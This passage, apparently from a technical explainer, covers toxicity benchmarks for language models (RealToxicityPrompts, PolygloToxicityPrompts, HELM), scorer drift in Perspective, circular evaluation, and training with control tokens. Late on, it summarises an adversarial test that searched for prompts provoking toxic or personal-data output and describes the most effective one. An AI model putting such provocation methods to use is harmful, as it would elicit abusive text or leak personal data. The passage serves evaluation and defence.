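| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

All five rows describe models that only continue a text, without the later training that turns such a model into a chat assistant. The figures are dated, but they are still a useful baseline for conditional training, which starts from the same kind of model.

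Model size made little difference. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the version of GPT-2 in the table, but the two scored almost the same. The training text seems to have mattered more, since GPT-1, which has the worst scores, was trained on a collection of books with a high rate of toxic sentences.

### What 25 samples do to a small rate

A toxicity probability of 0.48 sounds as if about half of GPT-2's output were toxic. The true rate per continuation could be far lower. If each continuation has the same chance r of being toxic, independently of the others, then

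toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − r)²⁵

With r = 2%, this gives 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. Solving the formula for a result of 0.48 gives r = 1 − 0.52^(1/25), or 2.6%.

That is the lowest average rate that can produce a toxicity probability of 0.48. The more the toxicity is concentrated in certain prompts, the higher the average rate must be. If half of the prompts never lead to toxic text, for example, the other half must have a toxicity probability of 0.96, which takes a rate of 12% per continuation. The average over all prompts is then 6%. Two models with equal scores can therefore differ severalfold in how much toxic text they produce.

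The number of samples affects the result just as strongly:

| Rate per continuation | 5 samples | 10 samples | 25 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 93% | almost 100% |

The last row also shows that the metric loses sensitivity at high rates. With 25 samples, halving the rate from 20% to 10% lowers the toxicity probability only from 99.6% to 93%.

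Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples. Gehman and colleagues generated 10,000 texts per model without a prompt and repeatedly drew smaller batches from them. For GPT-2, the average maximum was 0.44 in batches of 25 and 0.65 in batches of 100. In batches of 1,000, it exceeded 0.9 for most of the models. Readers therefore need to know the number of samples to interpret a figure for worst-case toxicity.

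*Plug and Play Language Models* had a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, the lowest in the study, but with 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. By the same reasoning as above, its value for 25 would be between 0.17 and 0.37. Further training on non-toxic documents reached 0.23 with 25 continuations, so these figures can't establish which method was better.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* points out that HELM departs from the protocol in more ways. HELM uses 1,000 prompts and five continuations for each, but with some models its default settings make the five continuations nearly always identical. Its main metric is the *toxic fraction*, the share of continuations that are toxic, but HELM counts identical continuations once and still divides by five. A model that gives the same toxic answer five times therefore gets 20%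 instead of 100%. HELM also uses Perspective's score for the first relevant passage instead of the score for the whole text. Its results can't be compared with those of Gehman and colleagues, even though both are called RealToxicityPrompts.

The toxic fraction is still useful when every continuation matters. It directly estimates how often a continuation is toxic, and more samples make the estimate more precise without pushing it up. Reporting it alongside the toxicity probability requires no extra scoring, since both use the same scores.

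### GLaM's variant

Dividing prompts into toxic and non-toxic treats a prompt that scores 0.49 like one that scores 0.01. Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *GLaM*, where they tested a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters. They generated 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, then plotted the toxicity of the continuation against the toxicity of the prompt, with human continuations as a baseline.

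The toxicity of the model's continuations closely tracked that of the prompts, whereas human continuations became slightly less toxic as prompt toxicity rose. Du and colleagues attribute the model's pattern to a tendency to be influenced too strongly by the prompt, for example by repeating its phrases.

The human line needs careful interpretation because it depends on how the dataset was built. Human continuations of harmless prompts look rather toxic because step 3 selected toxic sentences, many of which have a harmless first half. Toxic prompts often already contain the insult. A model whose line is below the human line for harmless prompts is less toxic than these selected sentences, but not necessarily less toxic than people usually are.

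For control tokens, this plot is more informative than a single average. A good token that works only on harmless prompts would lower the left end of the line and leave the right end unchanged, while one that helps the model recover from a toxic opening would flatten the whole line.

Du and colleagues scored empty continuations as 0 because Perspective doesn't accept empty text. They note that an empty continuation could represent a chatbot declining to respond. But under this rule, a model that always stopped immediately would get a perfect result.

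### When the scorer changes

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, researchers at Cohere tested how much the results depend on Perspective's version by rescoring the dataset in February 2023, about two and a half years after its release. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a 46% drop, although the paper reports 49%. The dataset originally had 25,000 sentences in each of four toxicity ranges. After rescoring, the lowest range had 48,600 and the highest had 5,228.

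Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" from 0.84 to 0.11, and the opening of an article about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, from 0.87 to 0.01. The new version also detected some obscene compounds and unusual spellings that the old one had missed. The later scores are therefore probably better, and a fair number of the original "toxic" prompts were never toxic, so the published results for toxic prompts partly describe how models continue harmless text.

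Most researchers keep the published labels for the prompts but score the continuations with the current version of Perspective, which makes a model look less toxic than scoring both with the same version, old or new. When the Cohere researchers rescored the continuations that Gehman and colleagues had released, the models looked less toxic than in 2020. When they also rescored the prompts, the toxicity figures rose, especially for toxic prompts, because the toxic group now contained fewer harmless prompts.

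HELM had a similar problem because it scored each model only once, when the model joined the benchmark. In April 2023, less than six months after HELM's release, the Cohere researchers rescored the stored output of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of them, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. A difference of 0.017 can move a model twelve places only if the models' scores are close together, so small gaps in such a ranking deserve little weight even when the scorer stays the same.

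Detoxification research was also affected. Rescoring the same text lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method published a few months earlier, from 0.332 to 0.236. Its developers had taken competing methods' scores from an older paper, so the published comparison mixed new scores with old ones. Rescoring all the methods together made UDDIA look worse relative to most of the others.

### What remains reproducible after Perspective

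The prompts and their 2020 scores remain after Perspective closes. Hartmann and colleagues released an archive of scores they collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026. It adds a second set of scores for RealToxicityPrompts, with 198,231 records, or about two per sentence. Each record has a date but no version number, because Perspective never disclosed one.

A developer can therefore still use either set of scores to reproduce the division into toxic and non-toxic prompts. Developers can also compare old models with new ones if the generated text was released, as Gehman and colleagues and HELM did, because a new scorer can grade both. If researchers published only the scores, others can't check or extend them.

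Using the archive to convert a new scorer's values into Perspective's could work tolerably for human-written sentences like those in the archive. It is riskier for generated text, on which the two scorers' values may differ in other ways.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is *circular* if the scorer that labelled the training text also grades the output. The generator learns from the scorer's labels, including the wrong ones, and its output then scores well for repeating the same errors.

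Suppose an untrained generator produces the following, and training with control tokens removes nine tenths of whatever the scorer flags:

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Open insults, which the scorer flags | 3% | 0.3% |
| Politely worded hostility, which it misses | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless dialect, which it flags by mistake | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Toxicity according to the scorer** | 4% | 0.4% |
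| **Actual toxicity** | 4% | 1.3% |

Toxicity as measured by the scorer fell by 90%, while actual toxicity fell by about two thirds. The 90% figure counts the near-disappearance of the dialect as part of the improvement. Under a second scorer that flagged half of the polite hostility and did not flag the dialect, measured toxicity would fall from 3.5% to 0.8%, or by 77%. The gap between 90% and 77% would show the developer that the generator had partly learned the first scorer's quirks.

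A developer can still grade the generator's text with the scorer that labelled the corpus, but this only tests whether the generator learned what the tokens mean. A toxicity score that hardly changes means something went wrong in training. If the score falls, the developer knows that the method works, but not yet how much less toxic the text is.

Gehman and colleagues' test of toxicity tokens was circular because the same scorer labelled the training data and graded the resulting model. Hartmann and colleagues later described this problem and recommended against using any one instrument for both tasks.

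The problem doesn't depend on Perspective. For the safety experiments in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters to judge its continuations. They then graded it with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1. Using models from different companies makes this result more credible, but both received the same written question about whether a text was safe, so both may miss whatever that question leaves out.

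In the quality experiments, GPT-OSS-120B was both the training judge and the only grader. It chose the trained model's text over the original model's in 86.3% of comparisons. Tan and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-120B generally worked better than the Llama judge for training. On generation quality, both results are circular because GPT-OSS-120B was grading a model trained on its own judgments.

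### A safer protocol

1. Fix the prompts, the number of continuations, their maximum length and the sampling settings before training. Run the untrained or ordinarily trained generator under the same settings, because published baselines are rarely comparable.
2. Score every continuation with the labelling scorer and with a second one that rests on separate annotations. Use open weights and keep a copy.
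3. Report the toxic fraction as well as the toxicity probability, separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts.
4. Have people rate a sample without knowing which generator wrote each text. Draw it from all score bands, as for the corpus labels, and add extra texts on which the two scorers disagree.
5. Measure quality on the same continuations, and count how many are empty or refuse to continue.
6. Publish the continuations with their scores, the scoring date and the scorer's version.

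The fifth step matters because a broken generator can look very safe. In one variant that Tan and colleagues tried, the model learned only from its own single attempts, with no judge. It ended up producing harmless but meaningless strings of words or symbols. Graders preferred its text to the original model's in only 2% of comparisons on ordinary openings.

Perplexity is a useful but insufficient check on quality. Gehman and colleagues found that it rose from 18.0 for plain GPT-2 to at most 19.0 for the detoxified versions they measured, and concluded that quality had not suffered. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so the developer also needs human or automatic ratings of the continuations the model writes.

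For a test that runs over several years, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* recommends keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores change, all the earlier models need rescoring. The scores should never change if the scorer's weights are stored, but the check takes little work and also catches changes in the surrounding software.

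### Models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the prompts, though often without the original protocol. Tan and colleagues include them as one of five datasets in their safety score. They generate one continuation per prompt, always choosing the most likely token, and GPT-OSS-120B classifies it as safe or unsafe. This measures typical behaviour instead of the worst of 25 attempts, so the results can't be compared directly with the 2020 figures. Li and colleagues also used prompts from the dataset in their 2025 experiment with 4chan posts. Both studies concern small models at the pretraining stage, where toxic output is still common enough to measure easily.

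It is less clear whether the test can still separate chat models from one another. In the broadest relevant comparison, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested 62 models on a multilingual successor. Average toxicity was about 0.33 for the worst models, which included two base models from the Pythia family. The three best were all chat models, at 0.078, 0.088 and 0.091. Such a test clearly separates some base models from well-trained chat models, but the best chat models have similar scores.

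At lower toxicity rates, the scorer's mistakes would hide most of the difference between models. Suppose one chat model is toxic in 0.1% of its continuations and another in 0.2%, and the scorer wrongly flags a further 0.5% from each. Over 25 samples, their toxicity probabilities would be 14% and 16%. The second model is twice as toxic, but the two would score nearly the same because most of the flagged continuations would be false positives. The prompts were also designed to be continued, and a chat model may instead treat half a sentence as a message to answer.

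RealToxicityPrompts is a reasonable test for a generator trained with control tokens, but its use for ranking finished assistants is doubtful. Safety tests for assistants don't replace it, because they measure something different. Jain and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with Llama Guard's and concluded that toxicity and unsafety are related but distinct.

### Other languages

PolygloToxicityPrompts has 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, or 425,000 in total. Jain and colleagues collected more than 100 million documents from two web corpora, scored them with Perspective, sampled equally from four score ranges, and split each document in half. The prompts average about 400 tokens, much longer than those in RealToxicityPrompts, because they come from documents instead of sentences.

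Toxic text was hard to find in some languages because one of the corpora had excluded pages containing blocklisted words. In nine languages, fewer than 0.01% of 5 million samples were toxic. Jain and colleagues therefore added about 70,000 machine-translated prompts, roughly a sixth of the dataset. The toxicity scores of originals and translations correlated at 0.725, so translation preserved much, but not all, of the toxicity.

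Their protocol uses 10 continuations of up to 512 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. Besides the two original metrics, they report *average toxicity*, the mean score of all continuations, which doesn't rise with the number of samples. For the multilingual models they compared, toxicity was lowest in Russian and Dutch and high in Hindi and Czech. It also tended to be higher in languages with less training text available. With Aya101, for example, it rose from 0.179 in the best-resourced group to 0.212 in the least-resourced one.

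Differences between languages may come partly from Perspective, which scores German more harshly than other languages and has missed at least one Hindi insult. Comparing models within one language is safer. Prompt length is also a concern, because 400 tokens of English is roughly 1,600 characters. If Perspective scored only the first 501, a prompt's score describes less than a third of it. Text quality is again a problem too. The smallest Bloomz model had the lowest toxicity of the multilingual models, but its continuations averaged 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Jain and colleagues suspect that short, poor text explains its result.

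RTP-LX instead uses human translations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which keeps the content similar across languages and makes them easier to compare. Jain and colleagues object that manual translation is expensive and that translated prompts can miss what counts as toxic in a particular culture. For example, an insult that German speakers use may have no English original to translate. The Qwen Team used RTP-LX to compare guard models, which shows that a developer can also use such a dataset to test the replacement scorer before trusting it to grade a generator in the same language.

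## Training the generator with control tokens

Training on labelled text requires almost no changes to ordinary training. In the code that Korbak and colleagues released, conditional training uses the same loss function and differs only in a dataset setting. In two experiments with generators of 124 million parameters, a toxicity token hardly changed GPT-2's output in 2020, but a similar token cut the average toxicity score by more than 90% in 2023. The experiments placed the tokens differently and counted different shares of the text as good, which probably explains much of the gap.

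### The objective and the recipe

Suppose a document consists of segments x¹ to xⁿ, and their labels give them the control tokens c¹ to cⁿ. Korbak and colleagues train the model to maximise the log probability of the whole sequence, tokens included:

log p(c¹, x¹, …, cⁿ, xⁿ) = Σ over segments of [ log p(cⁱ | everything before) + log p(xⁱ | everything before, cⁱ) ]

The last term provides the control, because it trains the model to predict each segment given its label. As a by-product, the other term trains the model to predict the label of the next segment, so a bad token becomes more likely in the middle of a quarrel. This does no harm in training, but it means the model will also generate control tokens.

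The procedure is as follows:

1. Add a good and a bad token to the vocabulary. In a new model, their vectors start out random like all the others. In an existing model, set them to the average of the existing vectors plus a little noise.
2. Insert the right token before every segment. With sentences of about 24 tokens, control tokens then make up 4% of the training sequence.
3. Leave some segments without a token, chosen at random.
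4. Train as usual.
5. At generation, put the good token at the start.
6. Set the probability of the control tokens to zero while the model writes.

In step 3, Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences untagged. This brought the model's predictions slightly closer to GPT-3's, which was their measure of general ability, and had a negligible effect on toxicity. They suspect that a model trained only on tagged sentences performs badly on untagged text, and that a few untagged sentences are enough to prevent this.

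Without the blocking in step 6, the model would often produce the bad token before its second sentence and then write that sentence to match, because most sentences in their toxicity corpus carried the bad token. For toxicity and personal data, they blocked both tokens, so only the first sentence directly follows a good token. Later sentences depend on that token's remaining influence and on the clean text already written. For Python style, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write the good one before each new line, and removed it from the finished code. Blocking only the bad token seems better for long texts. Alternatively, the software can insert the good token at every sentence boundary.

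Users should not be able to supply the bad token either. In the comments on a summary of the work by Korbak and colleagues, someone suggested deleting the token from the vocabulary and the model before release. This removes the simplest way to get the unwanted text, but the model can still write it and may do so when a prompt calls for it.

### GPT-2 with one token per document

Gehman and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-2. They took a random sample of about 150,000 documents from OWTC, put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" token before each one according to its Perspective score, and trained the model on them for three passes. When generating text, they put the non-toxic token before the prompt.

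| | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, plain GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| With the non-toxic token | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| With a list of banned words instead | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Expected maximum toxicity, plain GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| With the non-toxic token | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| With a list of banned words instead | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

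The token did no better on prompted text than a rule that needed no training and stopped GPT-2 from writing the words on a public list of profanity and slurs. The token also slightly worsened perplexity on ordinary web text, from 18.0 to 18.9.

Toxicity probability can understate an improvement, so the rate per continuation is a useful check. If all continuations are equally and independently likely to be toxic, the share that are toxic falls from 2.6% to 2.3% for non-toxic prompts (a reduction of roughly 11%), from 8.1% to 7.1% for toxic prompts (roughly 13%), and from 1.6% to 1.2% without a prompt (roughly 25%). These are still weak results for a method intended to control toxicity.

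### A new model with one token per sentence

Korbak and colleagues used the same architecture but started from random weights. They trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and put a token before each sentence, chosen according to the sentence's Detoxify score. They compared the resulting model with an ordinary model trained on the same text. The configuration of *hungry_saha*, the toxicity model they released, lists 50,354 training steps on batches of 64 sequences.

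Each model generated 4,096 texts of up to 128 tokens without a prompt. The average Detoxify score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the one with control tokens, a reduction of 92%. The score of the model with control tokens was still falling when training ended, which suggests that more tagged text would lower it further.

Korbak and colleagues also measured how much ability the model lost. After further training on each of eight language-understanding tasks, the ordinary model averaged 72.1 and the tagged one 71.4, a difference of about one standard deviation between repeated runs. The personal-data model did slightly better than the ordinary one, averaging 72.5. Conditional training did slightly better for both attributes on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On HumanEval, which checks whether generated programs work, the model with style tokens did worse than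 the ordinary one. Tagged models also wrote somewhat less varied text, but the researchers found no serious loss of diversity.

These results come from a very small model by current standards. When a reader asked whether they would change with billions of parameters, Korbak and colleagues said they weren't sure, but thought the steady improvement with more data might be weak evidence that larger models would benefit too.

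### Why the results differ

The most striking difference is the share of text labelled good. Korbak and colleagues chose a threshold so strict that, as they later explained, only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token and the rest got the bad one. Gehman and colleagues do not state the threshold for their tokens. If it was 0.5, as elsewhere in their study, about 97.9% of the documents were labelled non-toxic.

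Information theory shows how little such a label tells the model. If a share g of the text is good and the rest is bad, a label carries on average

H = g × log₂(1/g) + (1 − g) × log₂(1/(1 − g)) bits

For g = 0.979 this is about 0.15 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. But at generation the software only ever supplies the good token, so the more useful figure is how far that token alone moves the model away from ordinary text. For labels from a fixed threshold, a perfectly trained model moves by log₂(1/g) bits per labelled unit:

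| | 2020, if the threshold was 0.5 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unit | Document | Sentence |
| Share labelled good | 97.9% | About 5% |
| Average information per label | 0.15 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Shift caused by the good token | 0.03 bits | 4.3 bits |
| How much more common good text becomes | 1.02 times | 20 times |

In 2020, then, the good token meant little more than a web page, which GPT-2 already wrote, whereas in 2023 it meant one of the blandest sentences in the corpus. With the strict threshold, however, the bad token carries little information. By the same reasoning, a text that never gets the good label is only 1.05 times as common after the bad token as in the corpus. Korbak and colleagues report that their models tend to write toxic text after the bad token, but add that it "is not bad all the time".

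Where the labels are placed also matters. A page with a low overall score can contain an insult, so a model trained with document labels learns that insults occur in good text. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages of 40 sentences each. On the 21 pages labelled toxic, half the sentences are toxic, and every second page of the remaining 979 contains one toxic sentence. The toxic pages hold 420 toxic sentences and the others about 490. Even a perfectly learned document token would only lower the share of toxic sentences from 2.3% to 1.25%. A document token is also far from most of the text it describes. An average OWTC document has about 1,200 tokens, and GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 at once. In the 2023 experiment, the nearest control token was rarely more than a few dozen tokens away.

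Training length also differed. The 150,000 documents contain roughly 180 million tokens, so three passes come to about 540 million, a sixth of what Korbak and colleagues used. The number of control tokens differed far more, with about 450,000 in GPT-2's training, counting repeats, and roughly 140 million in the 2023 model's. GPT-2 had also already learned to write web text without control tokens.

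But short training can't fully explain the token's failure. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 for just as long on only the least toxic 2% of documents, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell to 0.23. Three passes could therefore change the model a good deal with suitable training text, which suggests that the loose definition of "non-toxic" was a major cause of the failure.

Finally, the two studies measured toxicity differently. Korbak and colleagues averaged Detoxify scores over unprompted text, while Gehman and colleagues took the worst Perspective score among 25 continuations. These measures can't be compared directly, but a rough conversion is possible. If the average score is 0.0011, at most 0.22% of the texts can score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the average higher. The chance of at least one such score among 25 unprompted texts is then at most about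 5%. The corresponding figure for GPT-2 with its token was 26%. Part of that gap comes from the sampling settings, because Korbak and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which favours the most likely words, and Gehman and colleagues used 1. Both studies graded the output with the scorer that had made the labels, and Korbak and colleagues also used those grades to choose the threshold. The true improvement in 2023 was therefore probably smaller than 92%, but these differences alone seem unlikely to explain so large a reduction.

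No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. It would be useful to repeat the 2020 study twice, once with the non-toxic token on only the cleanest few per cent of documents and once with sentence-level labels.

### Adding the tokens late

Training from scratch is expensive, so most developers would rather add control tokens to an existing model. Korbak and colleagues tested this approach by taking their ordinary model after 50% or 90% of its training and switching to tagged text for the remaining tokens (about 1.66 billion or 300 million, respectively), so every model saw the same total amount of text.

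Adding tokens only in the second half or the last tenth of training helped, but neither model did as well as the one trained with tokens from the start on any of the three attributes. For personal data, the average number of detected items per character was 0.0013 with tokens throughout, 0.0018 with tokens in the second half and 0.0023 with tokens in the last tenth. The gap was also large for toxicity. The gap would probably be even larger in normal practice, where further training usually makes up less than 2% of total training.

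Part of the late models' trouble came from the new tokens. Even when these tokens started with averaged vectors, results were worse for about the first 100 million tokens of training, a third of a 300-million-token run, before they improved. With one control token per sentence, 100 million tokens of text contain roughly four million control tokens, about nine times as many as in the entire 2020 GPT-2 experiment.

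Korbak and colleagues propose a "Fresh Start Hypothesis", that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, but say they don't have strong evidence for it. The late models had seen at most half as much tagged text, so the result could be due to the amount of tagged text rather than its timing. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, now a standard way to train assistants. Korbak and colleagues tried it but dropped it because their runs were not competitive with ordinary further training. A well-tuned version might have narrowed the gap.

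A developer with an existing model should plan to train on at least several hundred million tagged tokens, and should not judge the method by its first results. Late tagging is still a way to test a scorer and a threshold with less compute than a full training run. If a setting has no effect in this test, the developer should re-examine it before training further with it.

### Tagging only part of the corpus

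A developer doesn't have to tag the whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues point to the 2023 report on PaLM 2, a large Google model, as follow-up work that got good results for toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data. Tagging less data saves compute, because only the tagged part has to go through the scorer. An 8-billion-parameter guard model would add 89% to the compute for a 3-billion-parameter generator if it scored the whole corpus, but only about 4.5% if it scored one twentieth. A developer could use some of the saved compute to run a better scorer.

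The untagged text also keeps the model usable without tokens, which is how most people will use a general-purpose model. But the model sees fewer examples of each label. If 5% of the corpus is tagged and 5% of the tagged sentences are labelled good, the good token precedes only one sentence in 400. With partial tagging, it therefore makes sense to use a less strict threshold or to choose a tagged sample with more text from both ends of the scale.

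The tagged part should otherwise be a random sample of the corpus. If a developer tagged only forum posts, for example, the model would learn to associate every control token with forum posts, and the good token would change the output's style as well as its toxicity.

### Why toxic prompts remain hard

A control token changes the odds of toxic text, and the prompt sets the odds that it starts from. Suppose the label describes the continuation alone, and the model has learned it perfectly. Then

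odds of toxic text after the good token = odds without it × (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate)

With 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the factor is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. A prompt that leads to toxic text 60% of the time has odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. After the good token the odds are 0.158, which is a probability of about 14%. The same token is far more convincing on milder prompts:

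| Toxic continuations without the token | With the good token | Toxicity probability over 25 samples, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 93% | 25% |
| 60% | 14% | Almost 100% | 97% |
| 90% | 49% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

In the third row, the token removes more than three quarters of the toxic continuations, yet the toxicity probability barely changes. Some of the disappointing figures published for toxic prompts may hide similar improvements.

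The 14% is all toxic text that the scorer misses. Reducing it to 1% at the same false positive rate would require a recall of 99.4%. A stricter threshold helps only if it removes a larger share of the missed toxic text than of the harmless text. If it flags 95% of harmless text, as in a corpus where only the safest sentences count as good, recall has to exceed 99.5% just to match the original 14%. Detoxify may reach that recall for open insults, but it is less likely to for politely worded hostility.

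Real models also have the problem that the good token and a toxic prompt rarely occur together in training. If the labels cover whole sentences, a sentence that begins with an insult gets the bad token however it ends, unless the scorer misses the insult. The training data therefore contains almost no examples with the good token in which a sentence starts rudely and then becomes polite.

At generation, placing the control token after the prompt makes it apply only to the text the model adds. This avoids the contradiction, but it puts the token in the middle of a sentence, where the model never saw one in training. The configuration of *hungry_saha* uses this order for a test on difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, while Korbak and colleagues put the good token before the prompt in their adversarial test. A developer who expects many half-finished sentences could cut some training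 sentences in two and label the halves separately, which would supply many examples of a clean ending after a toxic beginning.

The results of the adversarial test fit this account. After ten rounds of searching for prompts that provoke unwanted text, the tagged models' average scores for toxicity and personal data were up to ten times lower than those of the ordinary models. The most effective prompt listed for the ordinary toxicity model led to an average score of 0.96, while the one listed for the tagged model led to 0.16. The tagged model's prompt was an opening quotation mark followed by an unfinished insult, much like the prompts that had defeated every model in 2020. However, the scores kept rising each round, with no sign of levelling off.

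For the other two attributes, the worst prompts drew worse output from the tagged models than from the ordinary ones. Given a list of five email addresses, the personal-data model produced 0.058 detected items per character, while the worst prompt listed for the ordinary model produced 0.036. For code style the figures were 0.71 and 0.41, although these include violations in the prompts themselves. After five items of a list, a sixth is by far the most likely continuation, and the good token evidently isn't enough to prevent it. A model with a low average can therefore still do badly on the worst prompts, so the output still needs checking when control tokens are used to protect personal data.

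### Making the token stronger at generation

A token that the model has learned only weakly can be strengthened without more training. The model makes two predictions for each next word, one with the good token and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. This is called *guidance*. If x is the next word and γ is the strength, then

p(x) ∝ p(x | context) × ( p(x | good, context) / p(x | context) )^γ

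With γ = 0 the token has no effect, and with γ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary conditional prediction. Higher values strengthen the token's effect beyond what the model learned. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is proportional to the probability that the text will turn out good if it continues with x. Guidance therefore works like the classifier-based methods that intervene during sampling, except that the generator acts as its own classifier.

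Suppose that after "Only an", the model gives "idiot" a probability of 10% without the token and 2% with it, so all other words together have 90% and 98%. For γ = 2, the weight of "idiot" is 0.10 × (0.02/0.10)² = 0.004, and that of the rest is 0.90 × (0.98/0.90)² = 1.067. Dividing each weight by their sum gives "idiot" a probability of 0.4%. With γ = 3, it falls to 0.07%.

The prediction without a token is only reliable if the model has seen enough untagged text. The 1% that Korbak and colleagues left untagged may not be enough, and tagging only part of the corpus would leave more. Alternatively, the software could use the prediction after the bad token for the comparison. Since 95% of their sentences carried that token, this prediction should be nearly the same as the ordinary one.

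There is some indirect evidence that adjustable strength helps. Gehman and colleagues also gave every word in GPT-2's vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty, learned from toxic and non-toxic documents, and multiplied it by a strength of 3. Although this method ignores context, it lowered the toxicity probability to 0.39 on non-toxic prompts and 0.80 on toxic prompts, further than their control token did. But perplexity rose with strength, from 18.1 at a strength of 1 to 19.0 at 3.

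Guidance needs two predictions per word, which roughly doubles the computation and gives up one advantage of control tokens over other sampling methods. It can also make nonsensical words more likely. If a word's probability is one in a million without the token and one in a hundred thousand with it, the difference is probably noise, but guidance with γ = 3 raises the probability to about one in a thousand. The usual precaution is to sample only from words that were already reasonably likely before guidance.

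More seriously, guidance amplifies the scorer's mistakes as well as its correct scores. If the scorer flags 20% of harmless dialect text and 5% of other harmless text, the good token alone cuts the relative frequency of a typical dialect word to 0.84 of its original value. With γ = 2 it falls to 0.71, and with γ = 3 to 0.60. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they increased GeDi's strength, so the prompts used to choose the guidance strength should include dialect prompts as well as toxic ones.

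### Training on the model's own output

Labels on a corpus describe what people wrote, whereas the remaining errors are in what the model writes. Lu, Welleck and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with Quark, which applies control tokens to the generator's own text. It repeats the following cycle:

1. The model generates continuations for a set of prompts.
2. A scorer rates them, and they join a pool of earlier continuations.
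3. The software sorts the pool by score and divides it into equal groups, or *quantiles*. Each group has its own control token.
4. The model trains on the pool with the tokens in place, under a penalty for straying too far from the original model.
5. The next cycle starts with continuations generated after the token for the best group.

This avoids several of the problems described above. The labels are always balanced because the groups are equal in size. With five groups, each label carries log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits, about 15 times as much as a toxicity label that applies to one document in fifty. The training examples include clean continuations of toxic prompts, which are scarce in a corpus labelled by sentence. The standard for the top token also becomes stricter as the model improves. For example, the cutoff for the best fifth might fall from 0.05 in the early continuations to 0.01 in a later,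 cleaner pool.

The rising standard can also reduce toxic text that a fixed threshold would let through. A veiled insult that scores 0.3 counts as good under a threshold of 0.5, but it won't stay in the top group once most of the pool scores lower. However, an insult that scores 0.01 will stay there through every cycle. Repetition may even make such text more common, because the model keeps training on the lowest-scoring text. A model trained this way therefore needs a second scorer and human readers even more than one trained on a labelled corpus.

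Quark also needs the scorer throughout training, not just once beforehand, and its labels are of little use for training another generator because they describe one model's output. It suits the last stage of training, when a model already responds to its control tokens but still fails on particular prompts. Starting from a model trained on the labelled corpus should shorten that stage. Korbak and colleagues make a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback. They expect it to need fewer examples than conditional pretraining to produce a usable assistant, and they think a model that has seen control tokens from the start might need less feedback training.

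## Conditioning on many attributes instead of one

A generator trained with good and bad tokens for toxicity lets users control only toxicity. Someone who later wants replies without medical advice has no token for that, because the training text wasn't labelled for it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of pre-committing, where developers who pick a few labels and later need another have to restart the training pipeline. Labelling many attributes at the start lowers that risk but takes more work and data.

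### What several labels require

Each attribute needs its own scorer, threshold and hand check. At about ten hours per check, ten attributes take about 100 hours of annotation. If ten scorers each wrongly flag 5% of clean text, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will label only 60% of entirely clean text as clean (0.95¹⁰). Ten label tokens before a 24-token sentence also take up 29% of the training sequence, compared with 4% for a single token, so it makes sense to write out only the unusual labels or to label longer segments.

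The number of combinations is harder to deal with. Ten binary attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Suppose that each attribute applies to 2% of the roughly 380 million sentences in OWTC, independently of the others:

| Attributes present | Number of combinations | Expected sentences for each combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 310 million |
| 1 | 10 | 6.3 million |
| 2 | 45 | 129,000 |
| 3 | 120 | 2,600 |
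| 4 | 210 | 54 |
| 5 or more | 638 | About one, or none |

More than half of the combinations would hardly appear in the corpus. Ficler and Goldberg found that a model can handle a combination it has never seen, but they left out only one combination and kept plenty of examples of each label.

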